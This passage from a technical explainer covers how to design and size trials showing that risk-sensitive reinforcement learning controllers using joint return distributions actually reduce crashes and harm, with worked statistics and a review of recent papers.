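| The improvement holds on a real system | Assign real flights to the controllers at random | Whether it would hold in other places or seasons |

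Checking whether two controllers act differently before comparing their crash rates can save a lot of simulation. Suppose they each fly 1,000 simulated deliveries under identical random draws and take the same actions throughout 998 of them. Those 998 deliveries end the same way under both controllers, so the crash rates in this sample can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What could make a joint controller safer

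If the drone executes one action at a time and each gust is independent of earlier ones, a policy's crash rate depends only on the marginal distributions, so no joint controller can have a lower crash rate than the best marginal controller with the same mean return. If the joint controller still crashes less often in the trial, either it learned more from the same data or the researchers tuned the marginal controller badly.

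*Look Back* (2026) uses dependence to learn more from the same data. It compares a run with generated alternatives that share its disturbances, which removes some of the luck from the learning signal. A benefit of this kind should fade as both controllers get more data, so the trial should include several amounts, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million simulated flights.

The advantage can last if the company splits parcels between routes, relies on a backup or wants to limit harm relative to a default action. In these cases, the trial should measure the quantity that depends on the coupling, such as the fleet's combined loss, the rate of joint failures or the number of deliveries that the new controller makes worse.

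### Choosing the measure in advance

Before the trial, the researchers should write down what counts as a failure, the level $\alpha$ for any CVaR, the default action for any measure of harm, and the largest acceptable loss of mean return. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure happens to look good. If there is no real difference between the controllers and the researchers test 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a significant difference.

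The measure of safety has to come from completed flights rather than the controller's own predictions. For example, a network with 32 particles can't represent a 1% chance of crashing, so a controller with a 2% limit on crashes would either treat an action with that risk as perfectly safe or wrongly reject it.

A lower crash rate means little unless the change in mean return is also reported, because a drone can avoid crashes by staying on the ground. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the trade-off between risk and mean return for a spacecraft that inspects objects in orbit. Its planner penalises the variance of the predicted return. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the 10th percentile of returns improved from −1.21 to 2.42, while the mean fell 26%, from 8.96 to 6.66.

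The same paper shows why variance can't replace a tail measure. The planner's most cautious policy had a variance of 20.2 and a 10th percentile of 2.42. A reference policy had nearly the same variance, 20.5, but its 10th percentile was −2.49.

Researchers should therefore run each controller at several levels of caution and compare crash rates at equal mean return.

### Which controllers to compare

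Comparing a joint controller only with one that maximises the mean can't show whether the joint distribution is needed, because marginal distributions might give the same gains. In *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), a planner that used only mean predictions collided in about 56% of runs. Using the full predicted distribution from the same model cut this to about 0.25%, even though the planner had no information on how different actions' returns vary together.

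A better trial includes five comparison controllers:

| Comparison controller | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Maximises the mean | Whether accounting for risk helps |
| Maximises CVaR using marginals | Whether the joint controller beats a standard risk-sensitive method |
| Maximises CVaR using marginals, but learns from paired samples | Whether the gain comes only from less noisy learning |
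| Joint controller with covariances set to zero | Whether the covariances matter |
| Joint controller trained on shuffled outcome tables | Whether any form of dependence between actions matters |

If the risk measure is static CVaR, the marginal controllers must be able to track accumulated reward. Otherwise, they will perform worse for a reason unrelated to coupling.

For a fair comparison, every controller should get the same number of simulated steps. An outcome table for four actions takes four steps, so a controller that learns from single actions should get four samples for every table the joint controller gets. The total can be large. In the pendulum test by Kaya and colleagues, each network trained on about 20 million lists of three returns, or 61 million returns in all.

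Each controller also needs the same amount of tuning, on scenarios that the final test doesn't reuse. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) warns about comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. For a CVaR controller, tuning includes the training level $\alpha$, because the best value may differ from the level in the final measure.

Setting covariances to zero only works for a controller that uses covariances. Shuffling works for any model that learns from outcome tables. Here are four draws of the wind from the first leg of the three-leg delivery, before and after shuffling the inland rewards:

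| Draw | Coast | Inland | Gap | Inland, shuffled | Gap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each route has the same rewards as before, but the variance of the gap rises from 1 to 5. The researchers should shuffle only among tables for the same state, since mixing states would also change the marginals. They should also keep each action's reward and next state together, because the dependence between them is part of that action's own distribution.

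Shuffling can make a controller safer by accident. In the table, the coast falls at most 1 behind the inland route, but shuffling makes it appear to fall up to 3 behind. A shuffled controller that limits harm relative to an inland default would therefore leave the default less often. If the default is very safe, the shuffled controller might crash less than the joint one, so the researchers need to retune it to match the joint controller's mean return before comparing the two.

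Replacing shared draws with independent ones is a similar control, but it changes two things at once. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) propose a robot planner that compares plans under shared draws, and intend to test it against a version with independent draws. That version would misjudge how often changing plans does harm, but its estimates of mean return would also be noisier. A cleaner control would use shared draws to estimate mean returns and shuffle the returns only when estimating harm.

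### How many episodes a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to show that a drone crashes on fewer than 0.1% of flights. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of $n$ independent flights without a crash would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at 2,995 flights. That many flights without a crash therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. With one crash, the company needs about 4,740 flights, and with two, about 6,290.

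A good controller can easily fail this test. If the true crash rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 flights without a crash is only 22%. To pass 80% of the time, the drone would have to crash less than once in 13,000 flights.

The flights also have to be independent. If the outcomes of $m$ flights on the same day have correlation $r$, they provide about as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent flights. With $r = 0.05$, 3,000 flights spread evenly over 30 days are equivalent to about 500 independent flights. If none crashed, they would support an upper limit on the crash rate of only about 0.6%.

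Comparing two controllers takes more data. To detect a difference between crash rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each controller needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

episodes:

| Crash rates | Episodes per controller |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 |
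| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

When crashes are ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many episodes to detect that one controller crashes half as often as another, because the comparison depends on the number of crashes. In the second row, the researchers would expect about 47 crashes with one controller and 23 with the other.

CVaR has the same problem. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an estimate from 1,000 episodes is the average of the worst ten returns. Suppose a crash returns −100 and happens on 0.5% of flights, while every other flight returns 0. The true CVaR is −50. A sample of 1,000 flights usually contains two to nine crashes, which puts the estimate between −20 and −90. Getting it within 5 points of the true value 95% of the time takes about 77,000 flights.

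### Testing both controllers on the same draws

In a simulator, both controllers can fly under the same wind and breakdowns. The appropriate test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose 5,000 paired flights give these results:

| | New controller crashes | New controller doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller crashes | 15 | 35 |
| Old controller doesn't crash | 10 | 4,940 |

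The old controller's crash rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%. Only the 45 flights on which they differ tell us which is better. If the true rates were equal, each of these flights would be equally likely to favour either controller. McNemar's statistic is

$$\frac{(35-10)^2}{35+10} = 13.9,$$

and a value this large would occur less than once in 1,000 trials if the rates were equal. An ordinary test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 0.004. When the controllers differ on only a few flights, an exact calculation is safer. It takes at least six such flights, all favouring the same controller, to reach 5% significance.

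Pairing helps more when the controllers share more crashes. If the true crash rates are 1% for the old controller and 0.5% for the new one, a trial needs about 1,600 pairs when the old controller also crashes every time the new one does, and about 3,100 when it does so half the time. If the crashes are independent, pairing doesn't reduce the sample size, and the trial needs about 4,700 pairs.

The difference in crash rates is a difference of two means, so the test is valid even if the simulator's coupling is wrong. But claiming that the new controller made things worse on the ten flights where only it crashed requires evidence that the coupling is right.

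### Making rare events common

When crashes are very rare, researchers can use importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. If condition $x$ has probability $f(x)$ in reality and $g(x)$ in the simulation, each simulated crash under $x$ counts as $f(x)/g(x)$ crashes.

Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets a storm, and the drone crashes in half of all storms and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then 0.05%. In 10,000 ordinary simulated flights, we'd expect five crashes, so the estimated crash rate would have a relative standard error of about 45%. If we instead simulate storms in half of the 10,000 flights, about 2,500 crash. We weight each crash by $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ to correct for the extra storms, which gives the same 0.05% with a relative standard error of about 1.7%.

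That small error accounts only for random sampling. If storms really occur on one flight in 500, the true crash rate is 0.1%, twice the estimate. The method also finds only dangers that the simulator contains and that the researchers thought to make more common.

Learned simulators can be especially poor at representing failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies models of robot tasks that barely distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. When the training data included 140 failures by the robot's own policy, one model valued failed attempts only 0.014 lower, on average, than matching successful ones. When the data instead included 140 failures that the researchers created by altering recorded runs partway through, the difference was 0.124. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the way they were created may not fully explain the result. Before using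 a learned simulator to estimate crash rates, a designer should check that it predicts failure for real attempts that failed.

### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far apply to a single trained controller. Testing a claim about a training method also requires accounting for differences between the controllers that the method produces.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a drone that crashes on 10% of flights, and the other nine produce drones that never crash. The method's average crash rate is 1%. A study with five training runs has a 59% chance of including no bad drone, and will then report no crashes however many flights it simulates. A study needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad drone. If a new method halves the proportion of bad runs, the trial has to distinguish 10% from 5%, which takes about 430 training runs per method.

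*SafeExplorer* (2026) shows how large this variation can be. The method lets a recovery controller intervene while an agent learns. In ten training runs, a simulated running robot fell an average of 164 times per run, with a standard deviation of 211. A rough 95% interval for the average is 13 to 315. When the researchers added noise to the robot's actions, the average rose to 388, but the runs varied so much that even this increase isn't statistically significant by an ordinary t-test. A study would need about 100 training runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 164 falls to 82.

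Following common advice on summarising training runs can hide the worst runs, which matter most for safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons of typical performance more stable, but it would usually leave every bad drone in the example above out of the average. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals, which is still useful here.

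The measures in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) are better suited to safety. They include both the CVaR across training runs and the CVaR across repeated runs of one finished policy. Patterson and colleagues also discuss tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains most training runs rather than the uncertainty in their average.

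A company that will deploy only one controller can train several, test each one and discard the bad ones. It then needs to test the chosen controller on thousands of new flights, because the results used to select it make it look better than it is.

### When the real coupling differs from the simulated one

To test whether a controller depends on the simulator's coupling, researchers can change the coupling while keeping each action's return distribution fixed. The effect depends on how the controller uses its actions.

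Suppose the default route fails on 10% of flights and a new route on 8%. In the simulator, every failure of the new route happens in weather that also defeats the default. The controller therefore expects no harm from the new route and switches to it. The table shows what happens after deployment under three possible couplings. The last column assumes that the company uses one route as a backup for the other:

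| Real coupling | Failure rate after switching | Flights that fail only because of the switch | Main route and backup both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the simulator | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Independent failures | 8% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Never fail together | 8% | 8% | 0% |

The researchers should train a separate controller under each coupling and check whether the controllers choose different actions. Counting a drone's failures under each coupling would not reveal a difference, because a drone that executes one action fails equally often in all three rows. The researchers also need to measure harm under each coupling, since it is zero in the first row and 8% in the last.

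For backups and splits, the real coupling directly affects failures. A good test is to train the controller under one coupling, run it under several others and report the worst result. The range of couplings should be based on evidence such as the weather log, because almost any pair of unreliable routes looks bad under the worst coupling the marginals allow.

### Evidence from a real system

On a real system, the company can randomly assign each day's flights to the two controllers, so that both fly in similar weather. A company with 1,000 flights a day could distinguish crash rates of 1% and 0.5% in about ten days. Distinguishing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take more than three months. Such a trial measures crash rates, but to measure harm, the company also needs a record of the weather and a tested model of what the other controller would have done.

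Claims about very rare events require a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human benchmarks for the same areas. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. At the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so we could learn very little about the taxis' fatality rate from a record of no deaths.

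The Waymo study compares whole driving systems on trips that were not randomly assigned, so it can't show which part of the software prevented a crash. To show that a model of joint returns prevented crashes, Waymo would have to compare otherwise identical cars with and without it.

### What published work has shown

The table applies this procedure to the three papers by Kaya and colleagues and to two by other groups:

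| Work | Recovered the joint distribution? | Changed decisions? | Reduced bad outcomes? | Traced the reduction to dependence? | Tested a wrong coupling? | Tested a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, in two small problems | No | Not measured | No | No | No |
| Kaya and colleagues, March 2026 | Yes, for fixed policies | No | Not measured | No | No | No |
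| Kaya and colleagues, August 2026 | Yes | Only in a one-step traffic split | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | No, they assumed a correlation | Yes | Estimated harm fell | No | In part | No |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | No results | No results | No results | No results | No results | No results |

Kaya and colleagues show a covariance changing a decision only in the traffic split, and there it didn't reduce bad outcomes. It moved the traffic from the safe route to the two ridges, which raised the mean return but lowered the worst possible one. Some designers will want to use covariance this way, to find risks worth taking.

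Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the missing result. They train policies for decisions over many steps, and subtract a penalty each time for the estimated probability that the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action. If $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of an outcome, $a$ is the action and $d$ is the reference, that probability is

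$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_d - r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_d^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data can't reveal the correlation $\rho$, so Li and colleagues try three values. They applied the method to monthly treatment decisions for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With a penalty weight of 5, the results were:

| Policy | Mean outcome | Estimated harm rate |
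|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Avoids harm, assuming $\rho = 0$ | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| Avoids harm, assuming $\rho = 0.5$ | 5.09 | 0.109 |
| Avoids harm, assuming $\rho = 1$ | 5.25 | 0.113 |

Estimated harm fell by 58% to 70%, and the mean outcome fell by 13% to 16%. The policy that assumed no correlation had the lowest harm rate, so these results don't show that modelling dependence helped. The harm rates are also estimates from an assumed coupling, not counts of patients who did worse. The policy that ignores harm has the same rate, 0.268, for every value of $\rho$, although the formula should give different rates. This suggests that Li and colleagues scored all the policies with one fixed correlation, which would have favoured the policy trained with that value.

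The study also includes simulations in which the outcomes of both actions can be calculated. Across 100 repetitions, the harm-averse policy had the lowest average harm. But the outcome formulas contain a single noise term. If both actions share it, as the formulas imply, it cancels out of the comparison, and whether treatment is harmful depends only on the patient's current state. In that case, a policy could avoid such harm using mean outcomes alone. The study compares the method with random choice, the past treatment policy and a policy that ignores harm, but not with a CVaR controller.

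Yang and colleagues' planner would be a more direct test. It keeps its current plan unless a new one has a higher estimated mean return, after a penalty for model uncertainty, and a low enough probability of doing worse than the current plan under the same conditions. They intend to restart a simulator with the same random draws to measure how often a change of plan actually lowers the return. They plan to compare the planner with versions that drop the limit on the probability of doing worse or use independent draws, but not with a marginal CVaR controller.

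The harm limit applies to each change of plan, not to the whole task. If each change had a 1% chance of harm, the most a 1% limit allows, and the harms were independent, a robot that changed its plan 100 times would make at least one harmful change in about 63% of runs. Harm is also measured relative to the previous plan, which may be dangerous. A trial should therefore count failures over the whole task as well as harmful changes.

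*Counterfactual World Models* reports better results from comparing actions under the same disturbance. A planner was given the outcome of one action, then chose another for the same starting state and disturbance. After two more attempts, it reached the goal in 51% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 9% to 24% for an ordinary predictor. The advantage depends on the disturbance lasting until the planner acts again. A disturbance that lasts, such as a long storm, can be part of the controller's state, so using it doesn't require a joint distribution of returns.

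As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a drop in a sequential controller's failures and traced it to the joint distribution of its action returns. A small first test could be run on the windy grids that Kaya and colleagues already use. The grids' outcome tables are known, so a researcher could add a dangerous cell and calculate each controller's failure rate exactly, without sampling episodes.
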